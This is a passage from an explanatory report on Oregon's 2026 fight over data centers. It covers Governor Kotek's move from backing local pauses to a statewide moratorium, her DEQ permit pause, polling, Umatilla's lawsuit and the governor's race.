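One answer is that councils have more freedom over a moratorium than over some tax breaks. Hillsboro said it had no choice about the spring applications, but its councilors could choose whether to pause construction, and did. The same government does not always control both, either. Clackamas County contains five enterprise zones but is a sponsor of only one, and Johnson and Huegel advised that it would need Milwaukie and Gladstone to agree before changing that zone's criteria. The county could start the process of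 halting data centers on its own land much more easily than it could end their tax breaks.

This answer does not work for the long-term rural exemption or the Strategic Investment Program, where local officials negotiate and vote. Those programs provide the largest exemptions, in the counties least likely to adopt a pause.

#### Kotek had supported the tax breaks

Kotek supported the exemptions before the dispute over HB 4084, voting as a state representative for the 2012 law that made them more valuable to data centers in enterprise zones. Drazan accused her of supporting "tax giveaways" for more than a decade, and in early September ran an advertisement suggesting that Kotek had "rolled out the red carpet" for the industry, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026).

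A politician can be right to change position, and the exemptions had grown far larger since 2012. Drazan was also in a weak position to press this criticism, because she had said she would not repeal the existing tax breaks. But Kotek's record does count against her description of the problem, since laws she had supported created part of the costs she accused the companies of leaving behind.

Kotek told the television station KOIN that in 2027 she would introduce legislation on data centers' energy use, water use and labor standards. She did not list taxes. Her spokesperson, Luke Harkins, told the Oregon Capital Chronicle that the list covered "only a few areas" and that more would follow from the committee's work.

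#### The election

Kotek made the statement less than three months before the election, after a Democratic senator had already lost her seat over the same issue. New evidence does not easily explain the timing. The committee had only begun to review what it had learned on 4 August and had published no findings, and Kotek had said a month earlier that she would wait for its recommendations. The changes since then were mostly political. Hillsboro had adopted its moratorium, Salem residents had protested against Verrus, and members of her own party had proposed a statewide pause.

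A political motive does not make the argument wrong, and voters are entitled to a governor who responds to them. The position also carried some risk for Kotek, because the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) strongly supports data centers and its Local 48 had given her campaign $400,000 in late June. Willamette Week found that this was by far the local's largest gift to any candidate since Oregon's campaign finance database opened in 2006. The IBEW estimates that 45% to 70% of a data center's construction budget goes to the electrical subcontractor. Endorsing local pauses while staying silent on a statewide one allowed Kotek to side with angry residents without threatening most of the union's work in eastern Oregon.

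### Responses from unions, industry and campaigners

Local 48's leaders did not respond to Willamette Week's repeated requests for comment after the statement. The national union was urging members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and for strong labor standards. When the newspaper asked Kotek's campaign about the donation, Araujo repeated that local governments were "doing the right thing" and added that data centers should meet high labor standards, a point neither statement of 7 August had made.

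Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had not answered Baumhardt's questions about the legislators' three-year proposal earlier that week. In its article on Kotek's statement, Daily Tidings reported that technology companies, trade unions and rural officials opposed voters' demands, but it quoted none of them.

Environmental and community groups thought local pauses were too weak. At a rally in Salem on 8 September, Emily Waldron of the Data Center Defiance Coalition said rural communities had not been able to update their codes to deal with the number of data centers arriving. "Only the state can give us enough time," Waldron said, according to Food & Water Watch's *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Her objection concerns the weakest part of Kotek's August position. The places with the fewest planners are the least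 able to write findings, hold hearings and draft new zoning within 120 days, and Kotek had offered them her support but no staff, money or extra time.

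## The statewide question in August 2026

On 3 August, four days before Kotek endorsed local pauses, four Democratic legislators proposed a three-year statewide moratorium. In a late July poll, two-thirds of Oregon voters supported a temporary halt to building AI data centers. But Kotek's advisory committee declined to consider a moratorium, and neither she nor her Republican opponent, state Senator Christine Drazan, endorsed a statewide one until September.

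### The three-year proposal

The sponsors were Senators Jeff Golden of Ashland and Courtney Neron Misslin of Wilsonville, and Representatives Lesly Muñoz of Woodburn and Farrah Chaichi of Beaverton. Legislative candidates Tammy Carpenter, who issued the announcement, and Myrna Muñoz, Lesly's sister, joined them. Both candidates had won Democratic primaries in May after campaigning against data centers.

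Baumhardt reported that the group was responding to public concern about energy and water use, the loss of farmland, tax fairness, community benefits and the industry's secrecy. Lesly Muñoz said Oregon should lead the nation in health care, education and housing, "not in data center construction". VanderHart (2026) pointed out in *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* that Oregon does not lead in construction, although it has more data centers than many states.

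The moratorium would cover new large data centers, but neither Baumhardt nor VanderHart reported a minimum size. New York's moratorium and Oregon's POWER Act both start at 20 megawatts, so lawmakers had an obvious threshold to copy. They would also have to decide whether to cover expansions and whether to let projects with applications on file continue. The second decision could matter a great deal because companies already had many data centers planned or under construction in Oregon.

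The sponsors planned to introduce a bill in the session that begins in January 2027. It would need a majority in both chambers, and the governor could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Maine's moratorium, which would have been the first statewide ban on building large data centers, failed when the governor vetoed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data center bans don’t protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026). Oregon's sponsors therefore needed to persuade whoever won the governor's race in November.

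The schedule also gave developers at least five months' warning. Under the goalpost rule, the old rules would normally still apply to applications filed in that time. The Legislature wrote the goalpost rule and could make an exception, but companies that had already spent money on plans would have good reason to fight the exception.

Golden thought opinion had changed quickly. In the spring he had tried only to exclude data centers from the state's property tax breaks. "It was a mild proposal that was treated as radical six months ago," he told Baumhardt. Heatmap, a climate news site, counted more than 500 local policies across the country that banned or restricted data centers, 40% of them passed since 1 June. Lawmakers in 15 other states had proposed moratoriums within a year, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, but only New York had one.

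The proposal's supporters in Oregon included the Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, conservation groups and farm owners. Four of the Legislature's 90 members sponsored it, and VanderHart wrote that other Democrats had not signaled they were ready for a pause of several years.

### "Not our charge"

The advisory committee met online on 4 August to start turning months of briefings into recommendations. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *DCAC Agenda* (2026) set aside 40 minutes each for the economy and jobs, water, land use, energy supply, energy costs and taxes, and a shared 40 minutes for air quality, transparency and school funding. Members then had 15 minutes to decide which of the public's ideas fit their assignment.

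A moratorium was among the ideas outside the committee's scope. Co-chair Margaret Hoffmann acknowledged that the committee had heard many calls for one but said, "That was not our charge." She said its task was to work out how Oregon could protect its air, land, water and tax revenue if data center development continued.

The members assumed that development would continue and therefore never evaluated a moratorium on its merits. Their refusal to recommend one is not evidence that it would be bad policy.

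Hoffmann's reading of the assignment was reasonable, but others were possible. Kotek had asked for ways to balance economic opportunities with clean energy and affordable electricity, which suggests better rules rather than a stop. But she had also asked the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee to recommend "actions that the State of Oregon can take", and a temporary halt is one if the Legislature approves it. The committee's *DCAC Process Overview Presentation* (2026) also listed a review of other states' regulations as the first step. New York had a moratorium by August, so the members could have studied it without exceeding their instructions.

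#### What the committee preferred

The members were most concerned about energy, according to States Newsroom's *Kotek data center advisors say no moratoriums, call for more state-local partnership* (2026). They generally agreed that Oregon should use the growth in data centers to attract private investment in energy infrastructure that would benefit everyone. They discussed requiring developers to build large batteries or clean power plants to serve both their data centers and local needs. Hillsboro, the city with the most data centers, had paused new battery storage facilities a week earlier, so that requirement could have been hard to meet there.

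The committee also favored closer cooperation between state and local governments and more disclosure of tax savings, jobs, wages, and water and energy use. Disclosure rules could apply to existing data centers, which a moratorium on new ones would not affect.

The members' careers may help explain their focus on energy. Hoffmann had advised two governors on energy policy, according to Newsberg, a local news site. Her co-chair, Michael Jung, directs a climate center at the consulting firm ICF. Bill Edmonds is a former utility executive, and Jean Wilson is a renewable energy executive who once led the Oregon Environmental Council.

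Lawmakers did not need the committee's approval to pass a moratorium. According to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *DCAC Session 1 Facilitator Summary* (2026), Jung said at the first meeting that Kotek would decide what to do with the recommendations, including when to involve the Legislature. In early August, the committee expected to publish a draft in September and hear public comments on the 23rd. States Newsroom reported that the final report would follow in October, while VanderHart reported that it would come at the end of the year.

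#### The senators' letter

Oregon's two US senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, had not asked the committee for a moratorium either. They both signed a letter to its seven members on 2 July, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026). It begins by describing data centers as critical to national security and then sets out seven concerns that constituents had raised:

- growing demand for electricity, including the use of eminent domain for power lines and the effect of more hydropower on endangered salmon
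- higher electricity bills and more utility shutoffs
- water shortages and contamination
- noise, and steam that had reportedly disrupted flights in The Dalles
- the rezoning of farmland
- tribes' treaty rights to hunt, fish and gather food and medicine
- secrecy about the effects on infrastructure and the environment

The senators asked the committee to consider these concerns in its recommendations and to say where the senators could help. In the letter, they made a case for careful regulation and left the committee members to decide what that should involve.

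On 4 August, the agenda mentioned neither tribal rights nor noise, and the members dismissed the concern about water use. The senators had written that a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. That figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to what a typical site uses.

### The DHM Research poll

DHM Research, an Oregon polling firm, surveyed 600 registered voters from 23 to 28 July, some by phone and others through an online survey linked in a text message. It set quotas for age, gender, race, education, region and party so that the sample would resemble the state's registered voters. The firm paid for the poll itself.

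In DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026), respondents said whether they supported or opposed ten policies on AI and data centers, including "Place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction." The survey found that 66% supported the halt, 25% opposed it and 9% did not know. Strong supporters made up 49% of respondents, and strong opponents made up 11%. The margin of error is 4 percentage points.

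The breakdown by party and region comes from DHM Research's *DHM Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026). The margins for the smaller groups were calculated from the number of voters in each.

| Group | Voters | Support | Oppose | Don't know | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 66% | 25% | 9% | ±4.0 |
| Democrats | 192 | 77% | 17% | 6% | ±7.1 |
| Republicans | 144 | 51% | 39% | 10% | ±8.2 |
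| Unaffiliated and other parties | 264 | 67% | 23% | 10% | ±6.0 |
| Portland area (three counties) | 253 | 66% | 25% | 9% | ±6.2 |
| Willamette Valley | 160 | 70% | 22% | 9% | ±7.7 |
| Rest of Oregon | 188 | 64% | 27% | 10% | ±7.1 |

Democrats were clearly more supportive than Republicans. In the poll, 51% of Republicans favored a halt, but the group was so small that the share among all Republican voters could easily be a little under half. The regional differences are also small enough to be chance. There is no sign that voters outside the Portland area and the Willamette Valley opposed a halt, but that group covers much more than the counties with large data centers, so views in Morrow and Umatilla counties could be quite different.

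Support on this question did not differ much by region, but the gaps by gender and education were fairly large. It was 73% among women and 59% among men, and 73% among voters with no more than a high school education compared with 58% among college graduates. John Horvick, a senior vice president at DHM, however, told VanderHart that there were no big differences by generation, education or region.

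#### Why news reports gave different figures

Journalists reported at least four figures for support for a halt: 66%, 67%, 58% and 36%. The correct figure is 66%. Axios reported 67%, perhaps by rounding two-thirds.

The 58% in Willamette Week's *New Polling Shows Most Oregonians Wary of AI and Data Centers* (2026) appears to come from a different question. DHM also asked voters which party was more likely to propose each policy, and 58% said Democrats were more likely to propose a halt.

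The 36% support reported in an OPB story that KLCC published on 8 September is almost certainly a typing error for 66%. OPB's own article in August gave 66%, and no answer to DHM's question about a halt came to 36%. The September story also reported that nearly 75% of voters opposed tax breaks, which matches the July poll's 73%, so it does not seem to describe a newer survey.

#### What the poll can show

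The results are good evidence that most Oregon voters disliked data centers and were open to some kind of pause, but weaker evidence that they supported the three-year bill. DHM did not specify in its question how long the halt would last, how large a data center it would cover or whether the state or a city would impose it. Someone who wanted only local pauses could have answered yes, so both Kotek and the legislators could cite the 66% as support for their positions.

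The question also asked specifically about AI data centers, while the legislators proposed to stop large data centers whatever their use. This difference probably mattered, because many voters disliked AI itself. DHM Research's *Oregonians Want Limits on Data Centers and AI* reports that 81% of voters with a negative opinion of AI supported a halt, compared with 40% of those with a positive opinion. Support might have been lower if the question hadn't mentioned AI.

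Offering a neutral option can also change a poll's result. In a national Milltown poll reported by KFGO, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers, 16% opposed one and 27% did neither. The two polls covered different populations, so they are not directly comparable, but the national result suggests that some of Oregon's 66% had no firm view.

DHM did not mention that a halt might mean fewer jobs or less local revenue. Mentioning this might have reduced support, though perhaps not by much. The firm's question about tax breaks did include "the construction and tech jobs they bring", and 73% of voters still opposed the breaks.

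The poll ended before Kotek canceled the Salem land sale and before the legislators announced their bill, so it cannot show how voters reacted to either. It also does not show how many people would choose a governor based on this issue.

### Drazan and Kotek in August

Voters associated a halt with Democrats and tax breaks with Republicans. In the DHM poll, 59% said Republicans were more likely to offer tax breaks for AI data centers, and 18% said Democrats were. Yet Kotek, a Democrat, had promoted a bill that would have lengthened some of those tax breaks. Stapilus (2026) argued on 6 August, in *Will data centers be Oregon’s big political issue this fall?*, that neither party had really made the issue its own.

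Drazan had said little about data centers by then, except that the state should respect cities' wishes. OPB reported that she supported communities that chose not to host data centers but opposed what she called an "arbitrary moratorium". Her position would have let Hillsboro refuse data centers and Morrow County keep approving them. In practice, it differed little from Kotek's. On 8 August, Daily Tidings noted that neither candidate had proposed a statewide solution.

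The candidates differed more in their records, and each attacked the other's weakest point. On 7 August, Kotek's campaign criticized Drazan's vote against the POWER Act. Drazan had also voted against a proposal to separate Oregon's tax code from a provision of the 2025 federal tax law that lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment at once. Data centers could have used the provision to reduce their state income tax by deducting the cost of cooling and electrical systems.

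Drazan focused on Kotek's past support for property tax exemptions. At a news conference on 25 August, she said she supported enterprise zones but that their requirements had made it "uniquely possible" for data centers to take advantage of them. She did not propose withdrawing existing tax breaks. Two days later, she said Oregon could not remain "the Wild West" for data center development and that no community should feel a data center was being forced on it.

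That comparison implies that Oregon had too few rules, but local choice would not add any state rules, and Drazan had voted against the main new one. Kotek could point to higher electricity rates for data centers, but her only answer on property taxes was the temporary pause, which she had at first resisted.

Republicans in some other states had gone further than Drazan by calling for moratoriums or an end to tax incentives. On 18 August, the National Republican Senatorial Committee warned in a memo about Ohio's Senate race that support for data centers was hurting the party's candidate there. Horvick told the Oregon Capital Chronicle, in an article that OPB republished on 30 August, that voters did not want candidates who were enthusiastic about more data centers. He described blaming an opponent for them as "basic blocking and tackling". Kotek and Drazan endorsed a moratorium within hours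 of each other in the second week of September, according to *Why data centers are suddenly in the middle of Oregon governor's race* (Dake and VanderHart, 2026).

### The case against a statewide halt

Technology companies, construction unions and rural officials opposed the kind of action voters wanted, for different reasons. The companies said little publicly in August. Amazon Web Services gave a fuller defense on 8 September, at a hearing of the House committee on climate, energy and environment.

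Amazon's representatives described the billions of dollars the company had invested in rural communities and the streaming services and apps that data centers run, OPB reported. "This is critical to how we live and work," said Courtney Lee, a senior policy manager at Amazon. She also said an Amazon data center used less water than local agriculture. Her colleague Sheena Sharma said Amazon had come to eastern Oregon before the "latest generative AI craze", but would not say how many of its data centers in the region were dedicated to AI.

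These are good arguments for having data centers, but they are less relevant to a pause. The legislators proposed to stop new data centers, so those already running these services could stay open. Amazon would have a stronger case against a moratorium if it showed that existing capacity could not meet demand for three years, or that building elsewhere would make its services worse.

The construction unions had a more direct objection, because their members depend on new projects. ECOnorthwest's preliminary estimates attributed about as many Oregon jobs to recent data center construction as to operations. A statewide moratorium would leave the operating jobs in place, but construction work would run out as existing projects finished. An electrician can wait out a 120-day pause in Hillsboro or drive to a site in another county, but three years without new projects anywhere in Oregon would be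 much harder, especially if, as the unions had told lawmakers that spring, many members were already out of work.

A halt would also leave some of the public's complaints unresolved, because it would not end existing data centers' tax exemptions or reduce their use of water and diesel generators. The Legislature could address those problems directly and let new projects proceed under stricter rules, as the advisory committee preferred. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that companies could lock in long tax exemptions while lawmakers write those rules.

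Rural officials objected to losing revenue and the power to decide on data centers themselves. ECOnorthwest's Terry Wirkkala told lawmakers at the September hearing that data centers east of the Cascades cover 15.7 million square feet, or about 270 football fields. "This should be left to the counties to decide what to do," said David Sykes, chair of the Morrow County commission. The disputes that led to the three-year proposal were mostly in western Oregon, but a statewide halt could hurt eastern counties more because data centers provide a larger share of their jobs and tax revenue.

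Jim Doherty, the Republican rancher who once served on the same commission, disagreed with Sykes. He thought regulating data centers could unite rural and urban Oregonians and said "the honeymoon is over" for the industry.

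## September to November 2026: from local pauses to a statewide one

On 8 September 2026, a month after she endorsed local moratoriums, Kotek endorsed a statewide one and stopped work on requests to use state land for data centers. On 9 October, she told the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issues air and water pollution permits, to pause those permits for new and expanding data centers until July 2027. Most large projects need these permits, so the directive came close to the statewide moratorium that Kotek had said the state had no authority to impose. She won reelection on 3 November. Eight days later, the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County asked a court to make DEQ resume work on the permits.

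### The Capitol rally

Environmental, public health and farm groups rallied outside the Capitol in Salem on 8 September, shortly before a legislative hearing on data centers. News From The States put the crowd at about 100, while Willamette Week reported several hundred. The organizers wanted the Legislature to halt new data center development for three years, and some in the crowd shouted for Kotek to declare a state of emergency.

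Kotek told them she supported a moratorium until Oregon could be sure companies would build data centers "on our terms". She added that the Legislature "needs to step up next year". KLCC described her as the most prominent Democrat in state government to support such a ban.

Until then, Kotek had said she would wait for her advisory committee before deciding what to ask of lawmakers. The committee had still not made its recommendations, and its deadline had moved from October to the end of the year, so its findings cannot explain the change. But political pressure had grown, and Drazan had started running the "red carpet" advertisement the week before.

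Kotek's moratorium would last until the state was satisfied with its terms, which could take less time or much more than the three years the organizers wanted. The organizers' moratorium would run the full three years even if Oregon wrote good rules in the first few months. Kotek did not say how large a data center would have to be for the moratorium to apply, and she was less specific than the organizers about expansions. Food & Water Watch, one of the groups behind the rally, wanted the moratorium to cover expansions as well as new large data centers.

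### The order on state land

Kotek used the rally to announce an order that did not depend on the Legislature. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she said. According to the Oregon Governor's Office, state agencies had to pause all requests that they had not yet approved for:

- easements and rights-of-way
- leases and rentals
- land-use permits
- sales or transfers of state property

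The order applies only to data center projects and runs through 1 July 2027, unless the governor or the Legislature changes it through statewide action. Kotek said the state should not move forward with data centers on public land while it was working to understand their demands on water, energy and infrastructure.

Her chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, wrote to agency heads the same day and asked them to report any pending work by 14 September. Agencies also had to report any request if they were unsure whether it was related to a data center. That instruction was useful because a developer can buy or lease land through another company, and Kotek had apparently not known about the Salem project when the state agreed to sell land for it.

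At the rally, Kotek's staff could not say how many projects the order would affect, but it appears to have affected none. By mid-October, information from her office showed that no state agency was considering a data center on state property, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026), which republished an Oregon Capital Chronicle article. Tamra Mabbott, Morrow County's planner, had also told OPB that she didn't think any data centers planned in her county involved state land.

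The order could still prevent new deals. It could also affect a project on private land if the developer needed to run a power line or water pipe across state property. But it did not affect the many projects that needed only private land and local approval.

### The letter to DEQ

In early October, DEQ Director Leah Feldon sent Kotek an update on how the agency was handling air pollution permits. Kotek replied on 9 October with a much broader instruction. According to OPB, it paused every air or water pollution permit for building or expanding a data center until July 2027. DEQ also had to stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or modify their own wastewater permits to accommodate data centers.

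The instruction on wastewater closes a likely gap. A data center that sends its used cooling water to a city treatment plant may not need its own water permit, but the city may need to change its permit before the plant can accept the extra wastewater. Without this instruction, a city could have accepted a new data center's wastewater while DEQ was refusing permits to the data center itself.

Kotek said she wanted time to "evaluate and digest" the advisory committee's recommendations and to leave room for lawmakers to consider reforms in 2027. Both reasons for the pause concern the policy timetable, so they would apply equally to a data center with heavy emissions and one with hardly any.

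Kotek did not announce the letter. Oregon Rural Action, which supports a three-year moratorium, obtained it and shared it on 13 October. Kaleb Lay, the group's policy director, said data center development would pause until the Legislature had a chance to act, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be".

#### A halt without a statute

A large data center generally needs a site, local land-use approval, electricity and pollution permits. In August, Kotek had encouraged cities and counties to withhold local approval. Under the DEQ directive, the agency withholds the pollution permits, so a county's support is no longer enough for a project to go ahead. DEQ already has the power to issue or deny these permits, so Kotek could act without a new law. The legal dispute is about whether she can tell the agency to stop making permit decisions.

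The permit pause was a bigger change than Kotek's endorsement of a statewide moratorium. Her August policy helped communities that wanted to stop data centers and did not interfere with the others. The pause overrides those other communities, including Umatilla and Morrow counties, whose officials wanted to make the decision themselves. Officials in eastern and central Oregon told OPB that they felt blindsided.

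New York's governor had used a similar method in July. Her executive order required the state's environmental agency to suspend certain approvals for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Baumhardt reported a lower threshold of 20 megawatts. New York's pause lasts until a state agency completes an environmental study, while Oregon's has a fixed end date. Oregon's also seems to have no minimum size, although smaller data centers are less likely to need the permits.

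The two Oregon measures differ from the proposed three-year moratorium as follows:

| | State land order | DEQ permit pause | Three-year proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 2027 session |
| Who acts | The governor | The governor, through DEQ | The Legislature |
| What it stops | Unapproved requests for state property | Air and water pollution permits | Development of new large data centers |
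| Effect on private land | Only if the project also needs state property | Stops projects that need a permit | Stops all covered projects |
| End date | 1 July 2027, unless the state acts first | July 2027 | Three years after it starts |

Under both of Kotek's measures, a company can still prepare to build by buying private land, applying for local land-use approval and negotiating a long-term rural tax exemption. If it files a land-use application during the pause, the goalpost rule requires the local government to apply the standards in force on the filing date. A company could therefore spend the winter collecting approvals and be ready to build when DEQ resumes issuing permits.

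### Which projects need a permit

Data centers need air permits mainly because of their diesel generators, which supply backup power when the grid fails. Loyd (2026) presented DEQ's overview, *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, to the advisory committee. In July, 39 data center campuses in Oregon had air permits, with 16 in Hillsboro and 16 around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla. The other seven were in The Dalles and in the Bend and Prineville area.

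The state's data centers had 2,482 large generators, an average of about 64 per campus. Their combined capacity was 6,328 megawatts, up from 135 megawatts in 2012. A pause on air permits has a large effect because almost any large data center built in the usual way needs dozens of new generators, and an existing campus that expands will probably need more.

An air permit limits how many hours a company can run its generators outside emergencies. The maximum is 100 hours a year, and most data center permits set a lower limit. Operators typically test each generator for half an hour every two weeks, or about 13 hours a year, which is close to the 12 hours Amazon reported to lawmakers. DEQ does not regulate emergency use at these sites, but a data center's total emissions of common pollutants must stay below 100 tons a year.

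New data centers must also assess their toxic emissions and show that they will not cause the surrounding air to exceed pollution standards. DEQ could therefore already examine each project's effects. Kotek's pause suspended that process for the whole industry, including companies that had chosen cleaner equipment. Since 2025, DEQ has offered a faster permit to data centers that install three kinds of emission controls on their generators. It had not issued any by July, but companies were becoming more interested. An exemption for those projects would have kept that incentive.

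Some projects may avoid the pause. A company that already has its permits can continue, and a data center without large diesel generators may not need an air permit at all. The clearest example is Verrus's project in Salem, which would use batteries for backup power and mostly air for cooling. Verrus could still be affected if it needed a water permit for construction runoff, or if the local treatment plant needed a modified permit to handle its wastewater.

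#### Amazon's proposed data center near Boardman

Amazon's next project near Boardman shows how much further the October directive went than the September order. The September order did not affect the project because the project did not appear to involve state land. But Amazon needed an air pollution permit before it could build, and DEQ had opened public comment on a proposed permit in early September.

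Residents sent DEQ dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing, and 700 people signed a petition for one, according to Oregon Rural Action. The permit was still under review when Kotek wrote to Feldon, and the group said Feldon would make the final decision. Under the directive, she would have to wait until July.

Projects at an earlier stage may lose less time. Antony Sparrow, a DEQ spokesperson, said the agency kept working on draft permits until they were ready for public comment and then stopped, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026). Boardman's permit had already reached that stage, so the pause seems to have halted it almost immediately. A company that applied in October might still be waiting for a draft in July even without a pause.

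Umatilla has projects on both sides of this line, or close to it. *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* (Megaw, 2026) lists four: one about two-thirds of the way through permitting, one halfway through and two under contract. The pause is most likely to delay the first. For the two under contract, uncertainty about what the Legislature will do may matter more than DEQ's schedule.

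### Amazon's response

Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, said Kotek's directive would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs" and hundreds of permanent ones. Kellogg also said it would halt billions of dollars in planned investment and reduce an important source of revenue for many communities and small businesses.

The difference between thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones fits what is known about the industry, but saying the pause would "eliminate" jobs is a stronger claim. The pause lasts less than nine months, so if Amazon builds the same projects afterward, most of the jobs will only be delayed. They will be lost only if Amazon moves the work elsewhere or the Legislature extends the pause. A delay still hurts construction workers who need a job this winter and small businesses that have hired people in expectation of Amazon's next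 project.

Kellogg also complained that Kotek had acted abruptly, without properly consulting workers, businesses or local governments. That is a fair description. The best defense is that advance notice would have encouraged companies to press DEQ for permits before the deadline, just as they had rushed to claim tax exemptions in the spring. But Kotek could have explained the decision publicly after making it, rather than leaving an advocacy group to reveal it.

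Amazon had long worked with local officials in eastern Oregon. In July 2023, less than a month after Kelly Doherty became a Port of Morrow commissioner, a company representative offered to introduce her to Sheena Sharma and Courtney Lee. They were the two employees who later defended Amazon's data centers at the September hearing, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). In 2026, the company also sponsored more local events to improve its image, and in October it pledged $1 billion.

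### Umatilla's lawsuit

The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County filed their petition in circuit court on 11 November, asking a judge to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits. Their lawyers argue that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any of DEQ's rules, so the agency must continue to consider each application on its merits. They call her directive a "categorical suspension" and say she exceeded her authority.

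DEQ declined to comment on the petition. In October, Kotek's office had said that the pause was "within the agency's administrative authority" and that Oregonians expected careful decisions about data centers. Only the first point is a legal claim, and a judge will need to know which law lets DEQ delay decisions for a whole industry.

The state could argue that agencies have some control over how quickly they work and that a temporary delay is not a denial. DEQ's decision to keep drafting permits helps this argument by making the pause look less like a refusal to work on applications. That decision may also make it harder for a company with an unfinished draft to show harm from the pause. But this delay differs from an ordinary backlog because it has a fixed end date and the governor ordered it for one industry.

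The petitioners can also point out that the Oregon Governor's Office had written that the state had no authority to adopt a statewide moratorium, and argue that the permit pause amounts to one. The state will likely answer that Kotek paused permits, not construction, and that a data center that needs no permit can still go ahead. That is accurate, but it becomes less persuasive if very few large projects can avoid the pause.

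#### The cost to Umatilla

In October, the city estimated that the pause would cost it $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water system improvements that developers were expected to fund. In the November petition, the city and county wrote that the pause threatened more than $1.2 billion in private investment still under negotiation.

The city's October figures are a better guide to what residents could lose than the $1.2 billion, which is money that companies might spend on buildings and equipment, much of it outside Umatilla. Tax exemptions could cover most of the resulting property value. The petitioners themselves said the deals were being negotiated, so the companies had not committed to spend the money.

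Even so, the smaller sums matter to a small city like Umatilla, which was counting on industrial developers to help reduce homeowners' property taxes for a new police station funded by a voter-approved bond. City officials said the effects could last two years or longer and extend to parks, streets, the county, schools, and fire and hospital districts. The emergency declaration of 20 October concerned projects and services that the city expected future payments to support. Megaw noted that it did not mean the city was already short of money.

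#### Secrecy agreements

Six days after the petition, Oregon Rural Action released records showing that Umatilla, Umatilla County and seven other local governments in the area had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon. The agreements renew automatically every three years. If either side ends one, its confidentiality rules apply for another five years, OPB reported.

The group also pointed to a 2017 email in which an Amazon representative declined to give Hermiston's city manager wastewater data unless the city signed an agreement. The email supports Kotek's argument that Oregon lacks the information to set good terms, though it has little bearing on whether her directive is legal. The email also weakens the case for leaving decisions to local officials, because residents cannot easily judge a deal when their representatives have promised to keep parts of it secret. Amazon has committed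 to stop using nondisclosure agreements.

By 18 November, the two sides had not argued the case in court. The pause will end in July unless Kotek extends it, so a final ruling could come too late to make much difference. An early order from the judge would matter more, because it could restart permits before the Legislature has passed anything.

Other cities moved in the opposite direction from Umatilla. The council in North Plains, a small city near Hillsboro, voted unanimously to begin work on a permanent ban. The city had considered setting aside 100 acres for data centers to raise tax revenue, but dropped the idea after residents objected to a large expansion of the urban growth boundary.

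### The fall campaign

In late August, Drazan still opposed what she called an "arbitrary moratorium". By mid-October, both candidates supported a moratorium and were attacking each other for not acting sooner, OPB reported. Drazan repeatedly brought up Kotek's past support for tax breaks, while Kotek criticized Drazan's vote against the POWER Act.

When Kotek announced the state land order, she also contrasted Oregon with President Trump, who she said was telling communities "to get out of the way of data center development". The contrast gave her a way to distinguish herself from a Republican opponent even after both supported a moratorium.

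A DHM Research poll for OPB found that nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban on data centers, and more than 70% opposed having a data center near their home. Both candidates had endorsed a moratorium.

The final debate took place on 13 October, the day the DEQ letter became public. Kotek had not announced the letter, even though it was her strongest action on data centers and Drazan had regularly attacked her over them. The Corvallis Advocate reported that in the preceding days her office had instead publicized her support for immigrant communities and an executive order on health care costs. For more than two months, she had also declined the Oregon Capital Chronicle's requests to discuss data centers.

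That silence makes the permit pause harder to explain purely as an election tactic, since a candidate who wanted credit for it would normally have announced it before the debate. But Kotek may have kept quiet to avoid a public fight with Amazon and the construction unions, one of which had given her campaign $400,000.

### The election result

Kotek defeated Drazan on 3 November, as she had in 2022. Polls in early October had shown a statistical tie, but with most votes counted she led by more than 8 percentage points, according to OPB's *‘I’m back to work’* (2026). If the margin held, it would be the largest in an Oregon governor's race in decades, slightly larger than Ted Kulongoski's in 2006.

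There is no good evidence that data centers decided the race. Both candidates supported a moratorium, so voters who wanted one could have chosen either. Kotek's lead grew after the permit pause became public, but the final debate and the end of the campaign fell in the same weeks, and the October polls may have been wrong. The Associated Press' *Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon* (2026) named homelessness, mental health and education as the issues she had campaigned on.

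Kotek did not attribute her victory to data centers either. At a news conference on 6 November, she said voters had chosen the candidate closer to their "values and vision", and rejected the idea that they were only protesting against Trump. Her priorities for the second term included housing, health care costs, schools and free preschool.

Kotek planned to propose bills on data centers and other subjects. She said lawmakers needed to pass a bill on data center "oversight and standards" in the first 60 days of the session, which begins on 19 January 2027. Her deadline therefore falls around 19 March, more than three months before the permit pause is due to end.

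That request was for regulation, whereas in September she had endorsed a moratorium. The two can be compatible because she had described the moratorium as lasting only until Oregon set its own terms. If lawmakers meet her deadline, they could have new standards in place by July and not need a longer halt. If they miss it, Kotek will have to decide whether to extend the permit pause or let DEQ start issuing permits under the old rules. She said she would not "stand back and wait for the Legislature" and wanted to see progress every month.

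## The advisory committee's reports and the choices before the 2027 Legislature

When Kotek endorsed local pauses in August, she tied them to the findings of her Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee. The committee published a preliminary document on 10 September and submitted its final report on 2 December, a month after the election. It recommended smaller tax breaks, cleaner power, and limits on secrecy and on where companies can build. News accounts of the final report do not list a moratorium among the recommendations.

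### The preliminary report

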